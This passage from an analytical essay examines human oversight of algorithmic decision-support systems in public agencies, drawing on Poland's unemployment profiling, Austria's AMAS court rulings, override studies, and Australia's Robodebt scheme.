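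The evidence from customer support is firmer. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents, some of whom received an AI tool that suggested replies during customer chats. The agents could ignore the suggestions. Those with the tool solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and customers were politer to them and asked less often for a manager. Newer and less skilled agents worked faster and better. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Unlike the bankers, the agents with the tool were given something to say to the customer.

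In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, where mistakes can be serious, software reduced radiologists' workload without reducing the number of cancers they found. The trial, described in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), divided about 80,000 women into two halves. In one half, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual. In the other, software scored the scans first, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. The half with software needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 244 cancers in it, compared with 203 in the other half.

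A radiologist still looked at every scan, and most of the time saved came from dropping the second reading. Where only one caseworker assesses each applicant, there is no second reading to drop, so any time saved has to come from her own work on the file. Whether that is harmless depends on whether she spends less time typing or less time checking.

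## The authority to overrule a system and the ability to do so

To overrule a system, a caseworker needs both formal authority, which is the right to decide otherwise, and effective authority, which is the knowledge, time and backing to use that right. Carla, the clerk who recognised the wrong score, lacked formal authority because her office forbade clerks to depart from scores. Ben's office had no such rule, but nothing in his file gave him a reason to object. The caseworker with 40 files a day had the right to overrule the system and could spot errors in the files she checked, but she had time to check only 20.

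One sentence in a manual is enough for an adopter to give staff formal authority to overrule a system. Effective authority also requires money for training and longer appointments, and supervisors who tolerate disagreement. An agency that mainly wants to look careful will be tempted to grant only formal authority.

### When a person is only a rubber stamp

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses "quasi-automation" for an otherwise automated process that includes a person only to approve the results. In one of his cases, a border police officer searches passengers whom an algorithm has picked out from airline booking records. The officer may in theory let a passenger go, but Wagner thinks this very unlikely, partly because the police also use each search to test whether the algorithm is picking the right people. He bases this judgment on conversations with people who know the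 work, not on a count of searches. The officer is nevertheless personally liable for mistakes, while the developers are not.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The table applies them to the caseworker in the employment office.

| Criterion | Sign of a rubber stamp | The caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Little time for each decision | 12 minutes a file on a day with 40 files |
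| Qualification | Poor preparation for this particular task | She can assess people, but may never have learned to check a score |
| Liability | Heavy legal liability if the system fails | Her signature is on every letter |
| Support | Little help with demanding or distressing work | Depends on her supervisor |
| Adaptation | The person adapts to the system, not the reverse | The score appears whether she wants it or not |
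| Information | Some relevant information is missing | She cannot see how the system produced the score |
| Agency | No authority to change the result, or hardly any use of it | She may override, if she types in a reason |

Wagner sets no thresholds, so the list can show that one job is closer to rubber-stamping than another, but not where rubber-stamping begins. The liability criterion also differs from the others because it concerns the organisation's motive. If the operator would carry most of the liability for a failure, the organisation may have put her there to carry it. Heavy liability does not by itself make someone a rubber stamp, since surgeons are heavily liable and are not usually seen that way.

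Wagner's last criterion is that a person with real agency should regularly change the system's decisions. Wagner thinks someone who almost always agrees with the system probably has too little agency. This criterion is the most useful, but also the easiest to misread, because a caseworker who agrees with an excellent system 99 times out of 100 may be doing her job well. A low override rate is a reason to examine the workplace, as several researchers did in Poland.

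### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in almost 350 Polish towns and cities used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people. Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska, sociologists at the University of Warsaw, describe it in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The tool had 24 questions, eight of which, such as age, sex and education, were answered from existing records. Counsellors answered the other 16 during interviews by ticking items on lists that the ministry advised them to hide from clients.

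Each answer earned points, and people with more points were supposedly harder to employ. The software combined the points into two measures, "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness", and assigned each person one of three profiles, which they could not appeal against. The first profile was for people who needed little help, and those in the second could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of the unemployed were given the third profile, which excluded them from the regular programmes and left them with special ones that job centres rarely ran.

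Unlike AMAS, the Austrian system, the Polish tool did not estimate anyone's chance of finding work. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports, based on internal documents, that the labour ministry had tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. The ministry later quietly changed the targets to 70% and 15%, which it expected to affect the classification of hundreds of thousands of people. It is therefore hard to say what would have counted as a wrong profile. A counsellor with the warehouse worker's payslips can show that his record is false, but a Polish counsellor had no comparable fact with which to challenge a boundary the ministry had set to meet a quota.

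The counsellor had the formal authority to change the result. Under the ministry's handbook, counsellors could do so if, for example, a client's attitude did not seem to match his answers. To make a change, she had to type in a justification, and the software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered all such changes. She did not have to give a justification for accepting the profile.

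### How often counsellors changed a profile

Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, according to a letter that the ministry sent to the directors of job centres in 2015, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. According to the same letter, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. That share is consistent with changes being rare, because the average counsellor had 234 unemployed people on her books in 2014 and, at a rate of 0.58%, would have changed one or two of their profiles.

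Other counts differ slightly. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports just under 1%, based on early statistics, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put corrections below 4%. The counts may cover different periods, but all are low.

Counsellors do not seem to have trusted the tool much, so automation bias is an unlikely explanation for their reluctance to correct it. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. To explain why even staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to correct it, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, point to the policy, the organisation and the ways staff found to work around the tool.

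Counsellors had little time for each interview. In one understaffed office, soon after the launch, an interview took about seven minutes and staff processed 60 to 70 people a day. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted at most four minutes, which left no more than 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. Counsellors had to write any justification for a change in those same few minutes. Staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change, according to AlgorithmWatch. The ministry could see every change in the system, while an unchanged profile did not stand out.

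### Changing the answers instead

Counsellors could also influence the result by choosing what they entered. The list of reasons why a client found it hard to take up work had 22 options, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for a homeless client she ticked "too much competition" if the only problem was the missing address, because employers don't want people without one. If the problem was hygiene, she ticked a lack of job-seeking and self-presentation skills. Another approach was to keep asking questions until the client mentioned a difficulty on the list. Some staff made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile regardless of their score.

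None of these workarounds is recorded as an override, so the 0.58% figure understates how much counsellors affected the outcome. But they should not be celebrated as hidden resistance, because the third one sent homeless people to the group that job centres helped least. Clients also could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, so they could not correct them. Anyone who evaluated the system later would find an ordinary profile, without the reason that an open override leaves on file.

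Practice also varied between offices. The clerks all had the same formal authority, but Niklas found in *Profiling the unemployed* that many treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis. A few adjusted it to match what the client hoped for.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research on oversight concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting. From the Polish case she derives four kinds of factors that shape what front-line staff can do: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It is easy to find an example of each in the job centres:

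- The policy was ambiguous, because the ministry wanted both an advisory tool and uniform decisions.
- The organisation gave counsellors large caseloads and supervisors who might object.
- Professionalism showed in whether a counsellor saw the diagnosis as her own job or the computer's.
- The technology required a justification for every change and issued a warning about it.

A counsellor could do something about the third of these. The ministry and the managers of job centres mostly controlled the rest, so a psychologist who tested only the counsellor's attention would miss most of the explanation.

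Poland's profiling system ended after a legal challenge, not because of overrides. The country's Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in a statute which data the tool could use. The government then abolished profiling from December 2019.

### What the law counts as a human decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented or where a law authorises the practice and provides safeguards.

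Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency can easily avoid it by putting a caseworker between the score and the letter and saying that a human decided. Wagner objects to this and would extend the rules for full automation to quasi-automation. The EU's data protection authorities had already tried to narrow the gap in 2017. In guidance that Wagner quotes, they required oversight to be more than a "token gesture" and to come from somebody with the "authority and competence to change the decision". Authority here is formal, and competence is one part of effective authority. The phrase does not mention time or a supervisor's backing, although oversight without them could hardly be more than a gesture.

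The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted that argument, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it.

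The judgment matters for decision support because it makes the law's application depend on what the person who receives a score does with it. A bank clerk's right to ignore the score does not settle how the law applies if she almost never uses that right.

### AMAS in court

Austria's data protection authority had banned AMAS in August 2020, effective January 2021. It conceded that the employment service's internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers. But the judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), records the authority's view that those guidelines did not bind the employment service and that nobody could review whether it followed them. The authority was questioning even the advisers' formal power to overrule the system, since the employment service could withdraw that power by changing its guidelines.

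The Federal Administrative Court sided with the employment service in December 2020. Three years later, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's highest administrative court (the Verwaltungsgerichtshof) overturned that decision and ordered a new review. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found for the employment service, ruling that AMAS was not prohibited automated decision-making, because the advisers kept real authority to decide.

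PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* gives the reasons. Advisers always interviewed job seekers before assessing them. They had learned in training to look for things the model left out, such as debts, housing and motivation. An adviser who doubted a score could ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction. The court said advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the computer's value in individual cases.

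The employment service also monitored how often advisers changed a score, so that it could step in if an adviser routinely accepted every one. Poland's ministry kept similar records but warned counsellors that making a change might attract attention. Similar monitoring can therefore encourage staff either to question a system's output or to accept it.

The court had less evidence about what advisers would actually do. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court replied that nothing indicated this at the employment service, given its guidelines and controls. But AMAS had never got beyond a pilot, so there was little routine use in which such signs could have appeared. The employment service's performance targets ignored advisers' corrections, which also counted against the court's view. The ruling is more persuasive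 in listing what effective authority requires than in finding that advisers had it.

The court's ruling came too late for AMAS. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that after the ban the employment service had to delete everything it had developed, at a loss of about €2.5 million, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one.

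The ruling gives adopters a reason to insist that staff decide, since the advisers' power to override was what made the system lawful. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gave such an assurance in 2026, saying that its staff always make the decision. This settles who has formal authority. Judging effective authority also requires knowing how many minutes staff have for each case and how often they disagree with the system. The Polish ministry's assurance looked much weaker once those two numbers came out.

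Article 22 protects the job seeker but does little for the person using the system. A court may find that the user had too little authority for her decision to count as human, but that finding alone will not release her from responsibility for the letters she has already signed and sent.

### When an override makes things better

Judges and regulators treat the power to override as a safeguard, but an override can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 are wrong. If staff accept all 1,000, there are 100 mistakes. The table shows what happens if they override some.

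| Overrides | Share of overrides that correct a mistake | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| 100 | 10%, as if picked at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 | 40 |

The first row uses roughly the Polish rate, at which almost all the mistakes remain even if every override is right. The other rows show that frequent overriding reduces mistakes only if more than half of the rejected recommendations are wrong. Since only one in ten recommendations is wrong, staff must be more than five times better than chance at picking out the wrong ones. A lower share can be enough if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For example, if wrongly refusing a course does far more harm than wrongly granting one, it may be worth granting several doubtful places to avoid refusing one good applicant.

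Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have been good at judging when to overrule a system that scores reports of possible child maltreatment. Since 2016, the system has given each report a score from 1 to 20, and the workers decide which reports the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) compared these scores with the ones the workers should have seen. The workers had changed their decisions when the system was introduced, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they followed a score less often when it was miscalculated, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

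This is good evidence that people can notice a faulty score in real work. It does not show that children were safer, because the standard of comparison was the correct score, not what later happened to the child. The evidence comes from one county in the early years of one system.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and who may depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to evaluate the judges' decisions. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The better judges seemed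 to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the worse ones seemed to overreact to striking events.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. The Allegheny scores were wrong because of faulty inputs, whereas the judges were mostly disagreeing with a forecast, which is much harder to do well. By this reasoning, the caseworker should trust her own judgment when the payslips contradict the record, and trust it less when she only has a feeling that a man will do well on the course. This should not become a rule, however, because the 10% of judges disagreed with the forecast usefully, and an agency that banned overrides would lose theirs along with everyone else's.

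Officials also do not always defer to the machine. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed street-level bureaucrats about how they used algorithmic tools. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgement. Less often they ignored it, and they rarely deferred to it. People may well describe themselves as more independent than they are, so these interviews are weaker evidence than a record of decisions. The interviews fit the Polish findings in one respect, since in both cases staff could follow a tool closely without believing in it.

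### A prediction that nobody had to follow

A field experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg shows how a system can influence staff who are free to disregard it. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) studied 86 caseworkers and 3,183 newly registered job seekers between October 2013 and February 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each person would be unemployed, and each caseworker saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of her cases. She had to write down her own estimate first. The employment service hoped that caseworkers would then give more attention to people at risk of long unemployment.

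Caseworkers who saw a prediction of 90 days or less of unemployment were more likely to hold a second meeting with the job seeker within a month. Those job seekers found work sooner, and their later wages were no different. Caseworkers did not give more help to people who were predicted to be unemployed for a long time. Sanctions, places on programmes and the number of applications that caseworkers demanded stayed largely the same.

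The algorithm's predictions were also poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. Both figures are low, but the caseworkers would have lost little by ignoring the algorithm.

Arni and Körtner explain the result as an effort to avoid blame. Supervisors in Fribourg monitor results and discuss cases with their staff. If someone stays unemployed for a year, the caseworker can normally say that it was a hard case. If the algorithm had predicted 60 days, she can't use that excuse, so she puts her effort where a bad result would look like her fault. Caseworkers who saw no prediction did not favour the people they themselves expected to find work quickly, which counts against the simpler explanation that caseworkers prefer easy cases. But the experiment varied only what caseworkers saw, not what supervisors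 saw, so its results fit the blame explanation but don't test it directly.

The Fribourg algorithm made no recommendations, so caseworkers had nothing to override, and the experiment can't show whether overrides help. It does show that formal freedom is not enough to keep a caseworker's judgement independent, because a prediction can change what she does just by giving her boss something to compare her with.

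### When overrides are rationed

A caseworker who knows that a recommendation is wrong is sometimes right to let it stand because she has a limited number of overrides. Perhaps a programme has few places, or her supervisor will tolerate only so many exceptions. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this limit as a budget, in which a caseworker has a fixed number of decisions to make and a smaller number of overrides. At each decision she sees how much good an override would do, which is nothing if the recommendation is already the best choice.

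Write V(t, k) for the most good she can expect to do with t decisions and k overrides left. If she saves her override now, she goes on with V(t − 1, k). If she uses it, she gains the benefit to the present client, call it g, and goes on with V(t − 1, k − 1). She should therefore override only if

g ≥ V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1).

The right-hand side is what the override would be worth if she kept it.

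Suppose a worker must make decisions for two clients, one after the other, and can override the system only once. Half of the system's recommendations are already the best choice, and in the other half an override would do 10 points of good on average. Saving the override for the second client is therefore worth 5 points on average. If overriding a wrong recommendation for the first client would gain him only 4 points, she should let it stand. She has noticed the mistake, wants to correct it and has the formal authority to do so, but the first client still ends up 4 points worse off than he would have been with the override.

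Pokharel and colleagues also prove that if every possible gain doubles, the caseworker overrides exactly as often as before, because the value of waiting doubles too. Her decisions depend on how the gains are distributed. If a few clients would benefit enormously and most only a little, she should save her overrides for those few. If the gains are all much alike, she should use her overrides early. Within the model, then, a sensible caseworker overrides more often when she has a bigger budget of overrides, but not when the decisions become more important.

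Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. Overrides in favour of a type of housing rose when places in it had recently become free, which is consistent with the model. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, although the researchers warn that staffing and intake schedules could explain this. The caseworkers did not receive recommendations from a system, so the researchers inferred a standard rule from past assignments and counted departures from it as overrides. The data therefore illustrate the idea more than they test it.

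A low override rate can have at least four causes: the system is good, the caseworker trusts it, she is afraid to overrule it, or she is saving her overrides for other cases. Only the second is automation bias, and the cause can't be identified from the rate alone.

### The case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require. Because the policies are based on the assumption that people can, governments go ahead with flawed or controversial algorithms that they would otherwise have to fix or give up. Green argues that the promise of oversight creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors "shirk accountability"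 for the harm the algorithms cause.

AMAS fits the second step fairly well, because the employment service relied on advisers to make up for what the model left out. The court found the system lawful because of those same advisers. The ruling may be correct under Article 22, but it still illustrates Green's concern. The case depended on whether the advisers could depart from the score, and a bad model with attentive advisers would have passed that test as easily as a good one.

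The first step is more open to challenge. Most of the judges in the bail study support Green's claim, but the Allegheny workers did what he says people cannot do. Experimental evidence also suggests that the right kind of pressure helps. In a laboratory study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants who knew they would have to account for their accuracy, or for their overall performance, made fewer of the mistakes typical of automation bias. They missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. On this view, the remedy for careless oversight is to hold the overseer accountable, and Green gives up on human oversight too early.

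This reply is convincing in Anna's case, since she might have opened the file before signing if she had expected somebody to ask. It is weaker in Ben's case, because his file contained only the system's summary, while the participants in the laboratory had other instruments that showed the truth.

What people have to account for also matters. Skitka and colleagues held their participants accountable for getting the answer right, whereas Polish counsellors had to account for changing the system's answer, whether or not the change was right. The easiest way for them to meet that demand was to change nothing. An agency that makes its staff account for changes in this way will probably get less checking than it had before.

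Whether Green or his critics are right may then differ from one office to the next, and the practical dispute is about who has to find out. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to get a democratic body's approval, before it adopts an algorithm. This is a reasonable demand. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that Poland's ministry tried out its questionnaire in 24 job centres in the summer of 2013 and used the results to get the desired share of people into each profile. In the same trial, it could have planted some wrong answers to see how many the counsellors caught in the five minutes they would have.

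## Conflicts of interest between those who adopt a system and those who use it

Poland's ministry would have gained little from planting wrong answers in its own questionnaire. The ministry would have had to explain a poor result, which could also have delayed the launch. Counsellors and job seekers stood to gain much more from such a test, but they did not decide what the trial was for.

The phrase "conflict of interest" has two meanings. Often it means only that two groups have diverging interests. The head of an employment office, for example, wants short queues and a balanced budget, while the caseworker wants enough time to get each file right. Neither is doing anything improper.

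Strictly speaking, a conflict of interest arises within one person's job. Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) describes it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to distort professional judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health. The conflict exists even if no misjudgement follows, so a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, even if she would have decided fairly.

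Diverging interests become a conflict of interest in the strict sense when someone with a stake in the disagreement has to give an official judgement on it. Suppose the minister asks the agency head whether the scoring system works. She has a duty to judge it honestly, but she also has a reason to favour it because she chose it. The caseworker would have the same problem if she sat on a panel evaluating a system that might replace her.

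### Who gains and who does the work

The computer scientist Jonathan Grudin (1988) explained in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* why managers so often buy software that their staff do not want. He looked at programs for people who work in groups, known as computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) applications. His first example is a program that schedules meetings by searching everybody's electronic calendar for a time when all of them are free.

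At the time, few people kept an electronic calendar except managers whose secretaries did it for them. Everybody else's calendar was empty, so the program treated them as always free and booked meetings they could not attend. For the program to work, subordinates would have had to maintain a calendar they had no other use for, mainly so that their manager could call meetings more easily. Grudin found the same disparity in recorded voice messages. Speaking is faster than typing for the sender, but the recipient cannot skim the message and has to listen to all of it.

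Grudin argues that people judge well what will be useful to people like themselves, which helps explain why managers approved such products. A manager sees at once how a scheduler would help managers, but she is much worse at seeing the extra work it would make for others. She may also overlook a program that would mainly help her staff. Organisations learn little from their failures, because a program for a whole group is hard to evaluate. An hour in a laboratory can show whether one person understands a spreadsheet, but not how a department will behave over several months.

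Grudin reasoned from case studies and did not measure how often the disparity between who does the work and who benefits causes projects to fail. Duckert and Bjørn observed two companies in 2023 and concluded, in *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later*, that his argument about this disparity still holds. They also cite research on health professionals who record extra data for the benefit of hospital management while seeing patients.

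Grudin's programs failed because staff could leave their calendars empty, but the caseworker cannot opt out of the score on her screen. Grudin noticed that an organisation that has spent heavily on a large computer system will retrain, transfer or dismiss people to make it succeed, which it would not do for a calendar. Decision support in a public agency is usually closer to the large system. It can therefore stay in use for years even though the staff get nothing from it, and the adopter misses the warning she would have had if they had stopped using it. Adensamer and colleagues cite a similar argument by Moradi and Levy (2020) that algorithms at work often leave an organisation's inefficiencies in place and pass their costs and risks on to the workers.

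In a 2017 study, the sociologist Angèle Christin compared criminal justice with web journalism. As Adensamer and colleagues summarise it, managers in both fields stressed how effective the new systems were and how modern their organisations had become, while employees avoided the systems as far as possible and relied on their own judgement.

Her study is now partly out of date. In the 2025 survey of public sector workers, far more people used generative AI than said their organisation had adopted it, so in that case staff were ahead of their managers in taking it up. People who choose a tool for their own paperwork benefit from it themselves, as Grudin recommended. The disparity he described would explain both findings, although neither study set out to test it.

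### One system, two accounts

An invented account shows how an adopter can honestly believe that a harmful system is a success. The figures are in millions of euros a year.

| Item | Amount | Who bears or receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from fewer posts | +10 | The agency's budget |
| Purchase and maintenance | −4 | The agency's budget |
| Time spent checking scores | −3 | Front-line staff |
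| Harm from errors | −5 | Affected people |
| **Adopter's account** | **+6** | |
| **Whole account** | **−2** | |

The adopter subtracts 4 from 10 and sees a gain of 6. Everyone together loses 2, because her budget does not include the staff's extra work or the harm to people like the man from the warehouse. She need not be hiding anything, since the remaining caseworkers do the checking during hours she already pays for, and most people who are wrongly refused never claim compensation from her.

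Judging by her own gains and losses, the buyer also has no reason to improve the overall result. Suppose she tells staff to stop checking, which saves 3 in staff time but raises the harm from errors from 5 to 9. The overall result falls from −2 to −3, but her own gain stays at 6. If staff kept checking and she had to pay for their time, her gain would fall to 3. If she also had to compensate everyone for errors, she would lose 2 and presumably not buy the system.

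An adopter who doesn't count the harm from wrong refusals can also reject a good system. If a program costs 4 and saves no posts, but prevents wrong refusals worth 7, it would produce an overall gain of 3, though she would count only the cost of 4.

Real accounts are much harder to write, because nobody knows exactly what a lost retraining place is worth. An adopter could also fairly object that the table leaves out benefits, such as shorter waits. But even a rough estimate is better than leaving an entry blank, because a blank counts as zero in practice.

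### Promises, blame and contracts

Adopters describe a system most optimistically before it exists. To get money for a new system, an agency often has to promise savings, and the finance ministry may cut the agency's budget by that amount in advance. Suppose the employment office promises savings of 10 and achieves only 4. The agency head is 6 short, so she has less money for staff who could check the scores. If she admits that the system is faulty and switches it off, she is 10 short.

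Fear of blame can have similar effects. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood distinguishes three kinds of strategy that officials and organisations use to avoid it. In presentational strategies, they manage what they tell the public, such as by making excuses or trying to change the subject. In agency strategies, they arrange who formally holds responsibility, so that a minister can point to an agency and the agency to a contractor. In policy strategies, they choose procedures that are unlikely to attract blame, such as a fixed rule that leaves nothing to judgement.

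Front-line staff can use these strategies too. A Polish counsellor who never changed a profile had found a procedure that protected her. But only the adopter can reassign responsibility. An adopter who does so to hide her own part in the results is engaging in agency laundering.

A vendor can protect itself by stating in the contract that its software only advises and that the customer's staff make every decision. This is reasonable up to a point, since the vendor has never met the applicant. SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, used much the same argument when it told the court that the lender decided. But if the agency's manual also leaves the decision to the caseworker, the contract and the manual both make her responsible, though she negotiated neither. Few such contracts are public, so it is hard to tell how common these terms are.

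A system also becomes harder to stop each time somebody defends it. A manager who ends a trial after a month has to explain that month's mistakes. If she has told parliament three times that the system works, she has to explain those statements too.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of these mechanisms because a royal commission read the internal emails. Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two figures differed, the person had to go online and explain why. If the person did not do so, the software divided the reported pay evenly among the fortnights of the period it covered, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the result.

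This method, known as income averaging, gives wrong results whenever earnings are irregular. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully declaring that she earns nothing. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her pay is A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits, and she has to prove that she didn't.

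Robodebt went beyond decision support, because the department wanted most cases to go through without an official looking at them. Staff still had to take the calls, explain the debts and review the disputed ones, so they were in much the same position as the bankers who apologised for loan refusals they had not made.

### Savings that depended on not checking

The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the royal commission's overview of how the scheme began. The Coalition government elected in 2013 had ranked budget control second among its priorities. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new minister for social services, announced that he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials in Human Services, already under pressure to find savings, had a proposal that suited him.

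Until then, compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment was most likely. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The new proposal covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken the officers 43 years at the old pace. The savings therefore depended on staff not checking each case. The department left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online.

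In its May 2015 budget, the government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Yet the department already had evidence that the method was unreliable. In 2014 its staff had compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to a summary of the commission's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released.

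The adopters did not all want the same thing either. A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law, and its lawyers advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging might be inconsistent with that law. A brief to ministers in February 2015 still said legislation would have to change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging, and said that no legislation was needed and that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

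Cabinet was formally the adopter, but ministers who had not followed the proposal's development knew less about the method than the officials who wanted it approved. Changing the law openly would also have been difficult. The commission thought a retrospective change to people's entitlements would certainly have met opposition in parliament and among the public.

### What the staff reported

Managers heard doubts about the scheme before it began. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations in 2014 about putting forward an untested proposal. Early in 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and the staff help desk about problems with the scheme.

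Taylor tried again in February 2017, writing in an email to Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, that the agency was in effect "stealing" from its customers. The Northern Daily Leader reports that Campbell told the commission she had not read all of Taylor's documents and had sent them to the relevant part of the department. She did not send them to the department's lawyers. This was a conflict of interest in the strict sense, because the people who ran the scheme had to judge a complaint about it.

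Luke Baker reviewed disputed debts from 2014 to 2017. Bannister reports in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that Baker told the commission the debt team used to explain each debt, but that these explanations were missing under Robodebt. The way the debts arose seemed "bizarre or magical" to him. Managers repeatedly told staff who raised concerns that the system was working as intended.

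The staff's trade union, the Community and Public Sector Union, complained to ministers and senior officials from early 2017 and published open letters. The commission found that the union got little meaningful response. In March 2017 its national secretary, Nadine Flood, told a Senate committee that the scheme was making more work because staff had to sort out incorrect debts (Crikey, 2017). This is a national example of Grudin's disparity. She also blamed years of budget cuts under both main parties. At the same hearing the union alleged that the department was monitoring staff emails and Facebook accounts to find leaks (Government News, *DHS spied on staff emails and social media over Centrelink robo-debt*).

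Flood was right about the extra work. The online system failed so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. Some employees told the commission that they had listened to callers attempting suicide. The monitoring, however, was only an allegation, and a union has its own reasons to oppose a scheme designed to need fewer staff.

The commission did not assume that the staff who gave evidence were typical, and people who volunteer for such an inquiry probably had worse experiences than most. But a later investigation by the Australian Public Service Commission supports their account of a department that did not want to hear bad news. SBS reports that the investigation found a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks, and that some senior officials had given junior staff unmanageable amounts of work and then deflected accountability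 for it.

### The department's part in its own evaluation

Human Services trialled the scheme in 2015. Only about 40% of the people it wrote to got in touch, so it was predictable that the scheme would calculate most debts by averaging. Nobody evaluated the trial properly before the national launch in September 2016, when the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had a debt based on averaging.

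Newspapers were by then full of reports of wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. He depended on the two departments for his evidence. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion, which allowed averaging "as a last resort", and withheld the 2014 opinion. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but told him, incorrectly, that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the concerns it raised.

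Human Services employees also had considerable input into the Ombudsman's April 2017 report. The Ombudsman criticised many technical problems but concluded that the debts were accurate given the information available and that the rules behind them reflected the law. From then on, ministers cited the report to anyone who questioned the scheme. A formally independent evaluation can therefore still reflect the adopter's view if the adopter chooses the evidence and helps with the wording.

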